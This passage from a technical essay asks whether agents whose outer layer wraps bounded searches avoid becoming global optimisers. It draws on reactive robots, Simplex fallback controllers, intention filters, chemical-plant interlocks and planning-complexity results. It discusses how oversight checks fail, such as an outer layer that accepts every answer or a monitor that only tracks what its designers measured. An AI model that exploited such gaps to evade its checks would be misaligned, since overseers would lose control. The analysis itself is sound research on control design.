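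Four details define the design: who poses the problem, how much time or computation the search gets, what test its answer has to pass, and what happens if the answer fails the test or comes too late. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example that shows all four. Engineers have a slow bubble sort that they have proved correct and a much faster sorting program that is too complicated to verify. They give the list to the fast program, which can rearrange the items but can't add, remove or alter any. A timer limits how long it can run. When it finishes, a checker reads through the result once to see whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

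Checking that a list of 1,000 items is sorted takes 999 comparisons, while sorting it with bubble sort may take 499,500. The final result is correct whatever replaces the fast program, and Sha points out that even a person could do that sorting.

Few tests are as good as this one. The delivery robot can easily check that a route avoids the laboratory and that the battery will last, but checking that no shorter route exists may take as long as finding the route did. So a test usually shows that an answer is acceptable, not that it is the best. This is close to satisficing, in which an agent settles for an option that is good enough.

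This design differs from a global optimiser in how the outer layer decides which problem to give the search. If the outer layer decides by comparing the expected utility of every possible course of action, it is another search, and the inner search is just one of its tools. A time limit on the inner search doesn't distinguish the two designs, since every real search has to stop at some point.

### Reactive robots

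Until the mid-1980s, the dominant view among AI researchers was that a robot should build a model of its surroundings, search for a plan, and then carry the plan out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two problems with this approach. The world could change while the robot was still planning, and a failed step could leave the robot carrying out all the later steps in the wrong place. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and press the emergency stop.

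Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed an alternative that needed no central plan. The controller is built in layers, each of which adds an ability. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching objects, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Engineers finish and debug each layer before they add the next. A higher layer can replace the signals inside a lower one, which otherwise runs as it did before. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the robot still does something sensible, because the lower layer's signals go through.

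The layers consist of small modules that pass messages, with no shared memory and no central control within a layer. The module for avoiding obstacles treats every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a pull in the desired direction, and the robot moves in the direction of the total. The module doesn't score candidate routes, but Brooks notes that the result is the direction of a minimum-energy path, so a simple sum can match the output of an optimisation.

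The highest layer in such a robot is the outer layer, since it can suppress everything below it. In a robot that only wanders and explores, that layer does not search. But Brooks's list of abilities went up to level 7, and it included planning routes at level 3 and making plans to change the world at level 6. If engineers added these in the same way, the outer layer would be a planner. The layered construction keeps the robot safe while the planner is busy, but it does not determine whether the outer layer optimises.

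By Gat's account, these robots raced around the laboratory while the older kind were still computing. The most ambitious, Herbert, had to find and fetch soda cans in an office. It was very unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the task without a mistake. Gat suspects that the architecture had no good way to manage complexity. Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning everything. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, had layers that passed advice down instead, and they collected objects through dozens of trials without failing. But neither could take on a new task unless someone rewrote its program.

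### A planner that gives advice

By the early 1990s at least three groups had arrived at the same remedy, which was to put a planner back in the robot without letting it drive. Gat (1992), in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, describes a system called ATLANTIS, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It has three parts:

- The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and keeps almost no memory.
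- The sequencer remembers what the robot has done and switches the controller's loops on and off. It holds a list of tasks, and for each task a list of methods and the conditions that suit them.
- The deliberator does slow work such as planning and map-making, which involves predictions about the future.

The sequencer, which is the outer layer, starts every deliberation and can stop one before it finishes. The deliberator puts its results in a database, where the sequencer treats them "only as advice". The sequencer does no search itself, because it has to respond to changes in the world as they happen. When a method fails, the sequencer tries the next one on the list.

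This works only if the robot notices its failures, so Gat designed the methods to detect failure reliably instead of trying to prevent it altogether. If three independent methods each fail 30% of the time and the robot always notices, trying them in turn will fail only 2.7% of the time.

One test used Robbie, a large prototype Mars rover, which had to visit three places, A, B and C, with no advance information about the terrain. It drove about 40 metres at about two metres a minute. The first plan was to visit B, then A, then C. On the way to A, its cameras detected new obstacles, the deliberator calculated that visiting C first would now be easier, and the sequencer changed course.

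In simulation, the rover also had to collect rocks, photograph roaming Martians and keep itself fuelled. It covered more than 30 kilometres in over 20 hours of running. During one run, the planner calculated that the rover couldn't collect the red rocks and still get home on the remaining fuel, so the rover went back to refuel first. On the way, an obstacle the cameras had missed blocked its route, and the lower parts steered around it without involving the planner.

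A smaller robot, Alfred, shows how little search such a design can need. In a 1993 contest it had to work out where it was in a maze, find a coffeepot and deliver it. Alfred followed walls and recorded its turns, and the deliberator compared the turns with a map until only one location fitted. The deliberator then planned routes by checking every possibility, which was practical because the maze was small. Gat reports that one person wrote all the contest code in three days, and that Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby.

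Architectures with very similar parts can differ in which layer is in control. In 3T, a close relative of ATLANTIS, the planner makes plans and the sequencer carries them out, whereas in ATLANTIS the sequencer calls the planner. A three-box diagram would look much the same for both, so identifying the outer layer requires knowing which box can interrupt the other.

### Intentions as filters

An agent can also limit its search by not reconsidering questions it has already settled. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) use the agent's existing plans to do this, because deliberation takes time and the world may change in the meantime.

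Suppose someone has decided to read a certain book today. She then has to work out how to get it, and she can limit her search to the library and the bookshop without reviewing everything else she might do with the day. Her plan also rules out options that conflict with it, such as spending the afternoon on a train. The plan can leave details open, so if she chooses the bookshop, she can decide how to pay when she gets there.

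In the proposed architecture, new options come from two sources. One component looks for ways to carry out existing plans, and another notices opportunities and threats. Every option then goes through a filter that checks whether it is compatible with existing plans. Options that pass go on to deliberation, which weighs them against each other, and the chosen option becomes part of the plan. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation to be worth using, so Bratman and colleagues allow it to make mistakes. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time.

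An agent that never changed its plans would do badly, so a second mechanism can override the filter. It holds a list of conditions under which the agent considers an option despite its incompatibility with existing plans. Bratman and colleagues call it caution when one of these conditions applies and the agent reconsiders, and boldness when none applies and it carries on. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets off with a new picture tube to fix a computer display.

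| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the repair is slightly better but deciding took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
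| A spare tube of an inferior type | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No, a quick comparison was worth making |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, the comparison would have delayed important work |

No filter can get all of these right. To deliberate only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would already have to know the outcome, and then it might as well switch plans without deliberating. If Rosie's designers make it more cautious, it will waste more time thinking, and if they make it bolder, it will miss more good options.

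Deliberation in this design may well optimise, since it weighs the surviving options and picks the best, but it considers only the options that the filter or the override lets through. It has some influence on the filter, because each decision becomes part of the plan that later options have to fit. The designer sets the override conditions, although Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust them if it noticed that it was often deliberating for nothing.

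### How often to reconsider

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested bold and cautious agents in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear. The agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and some holes were worth more than others. Effectiveness was the agent's score as a fraction of the highest possible score. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent carried out before replanning. A cautious agent replanned after every step, a normal agent after four steps, and a bold agent only when it had finished its plan.

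Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and each round of planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The normal agent plans three times and takes 16, and the cautious agent plans ten times and takes 30. But if the hole vanishes after three steps, the bold agent walks the other seven for nothing.

In the experiments, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while cautious agents had the advantage when the world changed fast and planning was quick. A bold agent improved if it also replanned when its target disappeared, and improved further if it reacted to a new hole nearby. Later experiments by Tileworld's designers, in a fuller version of the world, confirmed that filtering can help and found that how much it helps depends a good deal on the environment.

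The cautious agent runs the same loop as the global optimiser. That loop is ideal when planning takes no time, but in Tileworld it loses to a stubborn agent when planning is slow. The experiments are good evidence for commitment in a changing world, but only weak evidence about how wide each search should be, because Kinny and Georgeff's agents planned for one hole at a time and never searched over a whole route.

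### A simple controller that can take over

The worst outcome in Tileworld is a low score, but aircraft need protection from more serious failures. Control engineers often provide it with the Simplex architecture, which applies the idea behind the sorting example to machines. The architecture is unrelated to the simplex algorithm in linear programming.

A single rudder command can't be checked for correctness on its own, as a sorted list can, so Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. A complex controller, which may contain any amount of search, proposes a command, and a monitor estimates the state that would result. If the system would stay stable, the command goes ahead, even though it may not be the best one. If the command might lead to instability, the monitor rejects it and a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over.

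The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which by Sha's account had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Under a similar rule, the delivery robot would check before each move whether the move would leave it enough charge to drive straight to the charger. This wastes less of the battery than always keeping a fifth in reserve, because the robot needs only a small reserve when the charger is close. The rule needs a world model to predict battery use, but it doesn't compare plans, so an outer layer can look ahead without being an optimiser.

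Sha's guarantee depends on several conditions. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the monitor. The simple controller must run in time and work despite every kind of fault the engineers have allowed for. There must also be a boundary to check. In Sha's other example, a pump gives morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behaviour, but the pump can block a dangerous dose. A choice of career or a company's strategy has no comparable boundary, so an outer layer there has to use rougher tests.

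### Which layer runs a chemical plant

A chemical plant is a hard case for the definition, because it has optimisers near the top and rules above them. Control Global (2011), a trade magazine for engineers, describes the usual hierarchy. Scheduling covers the weeks ahead. Below it, one optimiser works on the whole site over about a day, and another on part of the plant over about an hour. Supervisory control acts over minutes, often by model predictive control, which uses a model of how the process will respond to search for good settings. At the bottom, simple feedback loops open and close valves within seconds.

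Each layer sends targets to the one beneath it. The whole system is meant to minimise cost while keeping variables such as pressure, temperature and emissions within limits. If the hierarchy ended there, a plant would look much like a global optimiser with a coarse model.

Even so, the plant does less searching than it could. In theory, one large controller for every valve should beat many small ones, but Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, argues that engineers have to weigh the gain against the cost of building and maintaining the model it needs. Model predictive control is common in refineries and petrochemical plants, but has spread to other process industries more slowly than its supporters expected in the 1990s. Engineers can also do some of the optimising in advance by finding a quantity that, when a simple loop holds it steady, keeps the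 plant close to its best operating point as conditions change. The loop then does nearly as well as a search would. According to Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, most plants operate well with simple control structures.

Operators sit above this hierarchy and can step in when an alarm sounds. If they fail to fix the problem, a separate safety system takes over, as ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes two of the safety system's tools. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and forces it back to a safe state, for instance by cutting the power. An interlock blocks a dangerous action before it happens, whether the command came from an operator or the control software.

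HSE's figures suggest why engineers don't leave this to the operators or the optimiser. An operator responding to an emergency typically gets it wrong one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. HSE doesn't let companies claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is about 11 years. The limit for the best protective systems is one per billion hours. HSE also wants the protection to be independent of the control system, with separate sensors and wiring where necessary, so that a single fault can't disable both.

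The interlocks rank above both the optimiser and the operators because they can overrule both. But HSE also expects plants to have procedures for overriding the safety system, with authorisation and a record of each case. Someone with that authority can switch off an interlock, so if the staff count as part of the agent, the outer layer is partly a management procedure. A relief valve, however, opens without a manager's approval when the pressure gets too high, so strictly speaking a plant may have no single outer layer, like a robot with a stop button that bypasses its controller.

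Wherever one draws the boundary, the interlocks have final control over hazards, and they do not search. The optimiser still makes most of the ordinary decisions, such as how much to produce and at what temperature. Studying the optimiser is therefore the way to predict next week's output, but whether it could blow up the plant depends on the interlocks.

### Identity as the outermost loop

Nobody has a diagram like this for a person, but in *On goal models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo proposed that the outermost loop in people maintains an identity. The proposal grew out of doubts about utility functions. A utility function can score any possible world, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. Ngo thinks that many human goals are more like detailed models of how things should be. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows how the parts should fit together and keeps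 moving towards that ideal, but may not know how to score every other cathedral, or whether to prefer a 60% chance of one to a 40% chance of another.

Control, in Demski's sense, works well close to the goal. Farther from it, people have to select among plans, and Ngo traces the standard they use to their idea of who they are. They keep their lives in line with that idea and avoid looking at evidence against it. On this view, a search for a career or a flat runs inside a process that works more like a thermostat than an optimiser.

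One reader argued that choosing a career is already control, because a student can live out only one. A dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the coach's favourite comes closer to selection than a dancer who has to choose before learning any. If the reader is right, Ngo doesn't need to appeal to identity to show that the outermost layer is control, but the conclusion is also weaker, because even a global optimiser is a controller in that sense.

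One answer to the question of where identities come from was that people adopt those that fit the identities they already have, in a chain that goes back to whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded. This doesn't put a reward-maximiser in top-level control, because reward may have shaped an identity in childhood without being able to overrule it now. The same answer included the example that people can endure torture without giving up who they are.

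Another comment is a stronger objection to the idea of an outer layer. Someone who wants to see their family decides to go to Chicago, and so needs to book a flight. But if the flights are terrible, they may reconsider the trip, so information flows up as well as down. The commenter describes the process as a search for a good setting of all the levels at once, which would leave no fixed layer above the search.

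Ngo's wording allows for this too. If people pick the plans "most consistent" with their identities, they may be ranking plans by a score, and a person who ranked every possible plan that way would be a global optimiser with an unusual utility function. The proposal describes a non-optimising outer layer only if people mostly notice that something feels wrong and correct it, without comparing all the alternatives. Many people plausibly live this way, but Ngo supports the proposal with examples and introspection, and calls the wider idea of goal-models "fairly inchoate".

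### An outer layer that accepts every answer

Critics of the design can object that the outer layer often has no practical effect. If it accepts every answer the search returns, the search determines what the agent does, even though the outer layer is nominally in control.

An outer layer sometimes adds little to the search inside it. In the Mars simulation, Gat's sequencer read the first step of the current plan and acted on it, so the planner effectively chose every destination. The loop around a chess program does even less. An outer layer that judged answers with the search's own evaluator would add nothing, because it would approve whatever the search had ranked first.

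The number of rejections is a poor measure of how much control the outer layer has. Suppose a search produces 10,000 answers, ten of them dangerous, and the outer layer's independent check rejects nine of the ten. The outer layer accepts 9,991 answers and so seems to have little effect, yet it has removed 90% of the dangerous ones. Similarly, some safety systems in industrial plants act less than once a year, but the plants still need them.

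Removing the search is a more informative test. ATLANTIS can still control a robot without its deliberator, although less cleverly, and an aircraft with a Simplex scheme can still fly on its simple controller, whereas a chess program without its search can't choose a move. An outer layer also influences behaviour by choosing which problems the search solves. If a robot always accepts the route-finder's answer but only requests routes between rooms on its list, it will never be sent to a destination that isn't on the list.

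So the objection holds against designs in which the outer layer poses one very broad problem, accepts whatever solution the search returns, and has no fallback. Such an agent is in practice a global optimiser, even if its outermost code is a simple loop.

### Many small searches

A second objection is that several bounded searches, each of which looks harmless, could together pursue a single goal as thoroughly as one global search would.

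The two errand planners did this because their shared exchange rate between battery and time carried the necessary information between them. Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the robot starts with any order of errands, searches for two to swap, keeps the swap if it shortens the day, and repeats until no swap helps. Each search is tiny and the outer rule is one line long, but the whole system is still an optimiser because the rule keeps whatever improves a single overall score.

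Bounded searches add up in this way when they serve a common score and something carries the results of one search into the next, and usually not otherwise. If the robot plans errand A without regard for errand B, it takes 30 minutes, and more searches for errand A won't help. A person's searches over a week may also have different aims, as when someone looks for the cheapest flight on Monday and the nicest hotel on Tuesday, with no fixed rate for trading money against comfort.

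So limits on each search can't guarantee a limit on their combined effect. If the robot allows every search to use up to a tenth of the battery's capacity, ten searches can drain it. A Simplex monitor handles this better because it checks the state the system is about to reach, however many commands led there. The battery rule would stop the robot when it had just enough charge to get back to the charger, even if every earlier decision had looked reasonable. But such a check covers only what its designers chose to measure. A battery monitor won't detect the problem if ten acceptable plans each leave another parcel in front of the fire exit.

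## What search costs at the top and lower down

The delivery robot gives its route-finder one second, which is plenty of time to find a way to the storage room. A search over everything the robot might do all day would make almost no progress in that time.

If an agent has *b* possible actions at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has *b*^*d* plans to choose from. Suppose the robot can take any of ten actions each minute and works for eight hours. That is 480 steps, so there are 10⁴⁸⁰ plans. A computer that scored 10¹⁵ plans a second could compare every plan for the next 15 minutes in one second. A computer a thousand times faster could do the same for the next 18 minutes.

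These plans are fixed lists of actions, but a plan that responds to events is much larger. Suppose the robot learns one yes-or-no fact after each action, such as whether the lift is working. A ten-step plan must then specify one first action, two possible second actions, four possible third actions and so on, which makes 1,023 choices in all. There are 10¹⁰ fixed lists of ten actions, but 10¹⁰²³ ten-step plans that respond to what the robot learns.

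### Twelve errands in 590,000 steps

Now suppose the robot has 12 errands and only has to put them in order. There are 12 × 11 × 10 × ... × 1 = 479,001,600 possible orders. A method called dynamic programming finds the shortest without trying them all.

Suppose the robot has fetched the coffee and collected the post, then delivered the parcel, and is now in the storage room. Whether it got the coffee or the post first, it has the same errands left and starts from the same room, so the search can keep the shorter route and discard the other. It does this for every set of completed errands and every room where the robot might have finished. The usual estimate for *n* errands is *n*² × 2^*n* steps, or 589,824 for 12 errands, about 800 times fewer than the number of possible orders. The number of steps still grows exponentially, reaching about 420 million for 20 errands.

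If each errand takes 40 minutes, the 12 errands fill the same eight hours that had 10⁴⁸⁰ possible plans. The problem is so much smaller mainly because of abstraction. "Collect the post" counts as one action, although it stands for 40 minutes of driving, turning and waiting for the lift, so the horizon shrinks from 480 decisions to 12.

The evaluator is also fast and exact. It looks up the distances between rooms and adds them. At a billion additions a second, even trying every order would take about six seconds. If scoring an order meant running a one-second simulation of the day, trying them all would take 15 years.

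Dynamic programming also requires the best remaining route to depend only on where the robot is and which errands are done. If Sam's coffee can get cold, the search also has to track when the robot picked it up, so it can discard fewer routes.

Planning the whole day can take far less work than planning the next quarter of an hour. Planning the day takes 590,000 steps when the actions are errands, while there are 10¹⁵ possible plans for 15 minutes when the robot chooses a new action every minute. But the search over errands, like any bounded search, will miss plans that can't be built from its list of actions.

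### Planning with incomplete information

Theorists usually study planning as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how hard it is to find the best policy, depending on what the agent can observe:

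| What the robot observes | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact state | P-complete | The time needed grows as a polynomial in the number of states |
| Part of its state | PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but the time is probably exponential |
| Nothing | NP-complete | The time is probably exponential, but scoring a proposed plan is quick |

The best policy for a robot with poor eyesight is at least as good as a blind robot's, but it is harder to find. The robot with poor eyesight needs a response to everything it might see, while the blind robot only needs a list of actions.

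Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent that only partly observes its environment most likely can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Training is a form of computation beforehand, so this limit applies to learned policies too.

Even a robot that sees everything may struggle to find the best policy, because the number of states can be enormous. Fifty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is locked, give 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that, for systems with very compact descriptions, finding the best policy can take more than polynomial time in the length of the description.

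Settling for a good policy instead of the best one may not avoid all this. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that for several kinds of partially observed problem, a fast algorithm probably can't guarantee a policy within a fixed amount or a fixed percentage of the best, and they proved in some cases that it can't.

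The problem gets somewhat easier if the robot considers only policies with short descriptions. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this version in the class NP^PP, which theorists believe is easier than PSPACE but still very hard. Even calculating the exact score of one small policy is hard, because the score is an average over all the ways the day might go. The robot can estimate the score by simulating a few thousand days, but the estimate may not show which of two similar policies is better.

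Some planning problems can't be solved by any algorithm if plans can be any length. One example involves a robot with seven possible states and a handful of actions, which knows all the probabilities but can't observe anything. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of starting probabilities, whether some sequence of actions gives the robot more than a one in seven chance of ending up in the right state. This holds even if everything else about the robot stays the same. Impossibility results for planning under uncertainty rest on the same type of problem. By contrast, a robot that stops work at five o'clock could in principle check every plan that fits into the day.

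These results concern the hardest cases of each problem, and an office building may be much easier. They are also a weak reason to prefer learned policies to search, because a trained network can't reliably produce perfect plans for these problems either. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay, suggests that direct optimisation performs poorly in rich environments for reasons that better algorithms won't fix. That is probably true if the aim is a perfect plan.

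### Sampling a few possible futures

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to plan whose cost doesn't depend on the number of states. The agent must be able to observe its state, and it needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. To choose an action, the algorithm does the following:

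1. It tries each of the *k* actions *C* times in the simulator, starting from the current state.
2. It does the same from every state that this produces, and continues to a depth of *H* steps.
3. It works back from the bottom, averaging over the *C* samples for each action and assuming that the agent will take the best action at each state.
4. It returns the action with the highest estimate at the top.

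The number of simulated steps grows as (*kC*)^*H*, where *k* is the number of actions, *C* is the number of samples of each, and *H* is how many steps ahead the search looks. With ten actions and ten samples of each, looking three steps ahead takes about a million simulated steps, regardless of how many states the building has. Looking ten steps ahead takes about 10²⁰.

A guarantee of near-optimal behaviour requires far more. The amount depends on the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. For an agent with two actions, a γ of 0.9, and a permitted loss of a tenth of the highest possible total, the formulas give a depth of 79 steps and about 55 billion samples of each action at every state. That is roughly 10⁸⁷² simulated steps, more than it would take to check all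 of the robot's 10⁴⁸⁰ plans.

A better algorithm could reduce this number, but Kearns and colleagues proved that the number must still grow exponentially with the horizon if the agent has only a simulator. Their proof uses a problem like a combination lock. The agent turns left or right at each of *H* steps, and only one of the 2^*H* endings contains a reward, with nothing along the way to indicate which. With 30 steps there are over a billion endings, and no method can do much better than trying them one by one.

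Most real problems have more structure that the algorithm can use. If many paths lead to the same state, the algorithm can combine them, as dynamic programming does with the errands. If only 1,000 states are reachable, the tree then never gets wider than 1,000. The algorithm can also take fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less. If it can estimate how good each state is, it can stop early and use the estimate instead of searching further.

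### Shorter horizons for inaccurate models

A short planning horizon reduces computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that it may also help an agent with an inaccurate model do better, even if computation is unlimited.

The explanation is a form of overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few data points follows the noise, and an agent that learns its world model from a few observations can likewise choose a policy that exploits accidents in the data. A longer horizon makes this mistake more likely because it increases the number of policies that could be best. If the agent knows the rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can be best when γ = 0, because only the next reward counts, whereas almost any policy could be best in some model when γ is close to 1.

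Jiang and colleagues measured the cost of planning with a discount factor γ when the true one is γ*. If the agent has tried each action *n* times in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

```
loss  ≤      (γ* − γ) R            2R          log(2 S A Π / δ)
         ------------------  +  ---------  √ ( ---------------- )
         (1 − γ*) (1 − γ)       (1 − γ)²             2n
```

Here R is the highest possible reward per step, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be best with discount factor γ. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which shrinks as γ approaches γ*. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gets more data. The best horizon is usually intermediate, and it gets longer as the data improves.

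They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. The agents learned their models from between 5 and 50 short runs. On average, the best discount factor for planning was below 0.7, a horizon of about three steps.

In another experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator but limited computation. The task was RockSample, a standard test problem in which the agent can't observe everything. A tree search sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. Searching to a moderate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A few thousand samples estimate the distant future poorly, so looking further ahead can lead to a worse decision.

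The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. With γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the short-sightedness term alone allows a loss of 90 out of a possible 100. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) call these bounds loose because the bounds ignore the structure of the problem. Building on *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, they account for how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. If today's recommendation doesn't change what a customer wants tomorrow, a shop loses no value by considering one recommendation at a time. But a robot that plans only three minutes ahead may never go to the charger. Their analysis also suggests that short horizons may help more when the agent can't see everything, because its actions then have less effect on what it will observe.

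A step can be any length, so a short horizon in steps can still cover a long time. Suppose a robot predicts each minute correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that it predicts all 480 minutes of the day correctly is only 0.8%. If it instead predicts how each of 12 errands will go, and is right 95% of the time, it has a 54% chance of getting the whole day right because it makes far fewer predictions.

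### When a learned policy pays for itself

An agent can avoid searching altogether by training a policy in advance. Suppose training costs *T*, each search costs *s*, and each use of the trained policy costs *p*. After *N* uses, searching has cost *N* × *s*, while the policy has cost *T* + *N* × *p*. The policy is therefore cheaper when

*N* > *T* / (*s* − *p*).

If training takes 100 hours of computing and the policy saves ten seconds of computing per use, the time saved equals the training time after 36,000 uses. A robot that uses the policy to plan 200 routes a day will reach that number in six months. If it uses the policy only to plan its day each morning, it will take almost 99 years. A company with 1,000 robots could share one policy for planning the day and reach 36,000 uses in 36 days.

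If the policy gives worse answers than the search, it saves less time per use. Suppose its routes take four seconds longer to drive, and a second of driving counts the same as a second of computing. The saving then falls from ten seconds to six, and the policy has to be used 60,000 times to make up for the time spent producing it. If its routes take more than ten seconds longer, it never makes up that time. A change to the building can also make the policy out of date before it has done so.

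Training requires examples as well as computing time. According to the summary of Millidge's essay, a tree search can play chess or Go far better than any human if it has the rules and enough computing power, while a purely learned player has to train on millions of games. Search can generate some of the examples, but only if the agent has a model to search.

All of this favours learned policies for decisions that come up constantly and search for rare ones. High-level decisions are usually rare, so compute requirements seem to favour search at the top, contrary to the usual argument.

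### Can a search consider enough plans?

Shah's doubts about search, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, were partly about how much computation it takes. A model with 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best, so most of the work has to go into generating good candidates.

A better plan generator can improve the result more than a larger search. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve and the evaluator never makes a mistake. On average, the best of ten plans will be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million will be 4.9 better. Comparing 100,000 times as many plans therefore adds only 3.4 standard deviations. A generator that improved the typical plan by four standard deviations could produce a better result with only ten plans. A real evaluator does make mistakes, and comparing more plans gives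 it more chances to overrate one.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating search as guess-and-check. Most search algorithms don't examine plans one at a time. In a city with 100 streets running north and 100 running east, the robot has about 2 × 10⁵⁸ routes from one corner to the opposite one, even if it never turns back. A standard route-finder can identify the fastest after processing each of the 10,000 crossings at most once. The number of plans is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a search needs, unless the problem is like the combination lock, where partial plans provide no information.

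Shah knew about these algorithms and thought their success depended on heuristics, such as A*'s estimate of the distance left, and that good heuristics are specific to one setting and one goal. For example, the evaluators and tables of solved endgames in chess programs are designed for winning, and would be of little use to a program that had to keep as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth answered that an agent can generate heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means removing some of its constraints. For example, removing the walls from a maze gives A*'s straight-line estimate. This estimate is never too high, because adding walls can't make the route shorter. It also works for any destination, so the agent doesn't need a new heuristic for every goal.

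Relaxation doesn't always work well. If the robot needs to reach a room directly above it and the only lift is at the other end of the building, the straight-line distance might be four metres and the actual route 120. A* will then search most of the floor near the robot before it tries the lift. A heuristic that accounts for lifts would help, but someone would have to program it or the robot would have to learn it.

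A search that calls itself on smaller problems, as Wentworth describes, can have far fewer plans to consider. If the robot's day has 10⁴⁸⁰ possible plans, and it knows where it should be every five minutes, it has 96 separate problems with 10⁵ plans each, or 9.6 million plans in total. If it has ten candidate locations for each checkpoint and considers every pair of locations at consecutive checkpoints, the total is still under a billion. This works only if the five-minute pieces don't affect each other in other ways, for example by using the same battery. Something also has to suggest the right checkpoints, because the search will miss the best plan if that plan doesn't pass through the candidate locations.

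*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a search that works mainly by starting with the constraints of a problem, finding a rough solution, and treating the gaps in that solution as new problems. Someone planning a trip might first decide to fly, which leaves the problem of getting to the airport. Such a search spends little time comparing complete plans.

I think Wentworth is right that the number of possible plans doesn't rule out search at the top, but Shah's point about generating plans still matters because the agent also has to get its abstractions and checkpoints from some process. Another commenter noted that AlphaGo is given much of its abstraction. Its possible actions are whole moves, so it never has to consider how to move a hand. An agent in an office has to learn which groups of actions are worth treating as one step, and it may learn this from experience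 in a particular domain, as Shah expected.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

High-level decisions can also justify more computation because more depends on them. A 40-year career takes about 80,000 hours, so a full working week spent choosing one is 0.05% of that time. The same share of a ten-minute walk is 0.3 seconds. A minute of planning is worthwhile if it finds an order of errands that saves the robot half an hour, but not if it only shortens a single route by five seconds.

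An exponential search remains infeasible even when the stakes are higher. If an agent chooses among ten possible actions each minute, a thousand times more computation lets it search only three minutes further ahead. Extra time is useful at the top level if the agent has a coarse model and good heuristics, or if it can use the time to improve them.

Rare decisions also provide little data. The robot can learn from thousands of trips down the same corridor, but most people choose a career only a few times, so their models of how a career will turn out are likely to be poor. The results on horizons suggest that planning every detail decades ahead could make the choice worse.

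High-level decisions are rare only if the agent doesn't keep reopening them. Suppose a robot takes ten seconds to plan its day. If it plans in the morning and again after each of 12 errands, it spends 130 seconds planning. The global optimiser's basic loop replans after every observation. With one observation a minute, that is 480 plans and 80 minutes of computing in an eight-hour day. The optimiser can avoid much of this computing by reusing earlier calculations when nothing unexpected happens, but it then needs a way to tell which surprises justify a new search.

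## Who decides how long to search

The delivery robot's route-finder has one second to find a route, though it might find a shortcut if it had two seconds, or need only half a second. It also has to consider routes in some order, and if it stops early, the order determines which routes it misses. Something has to set both the time limit and the order.

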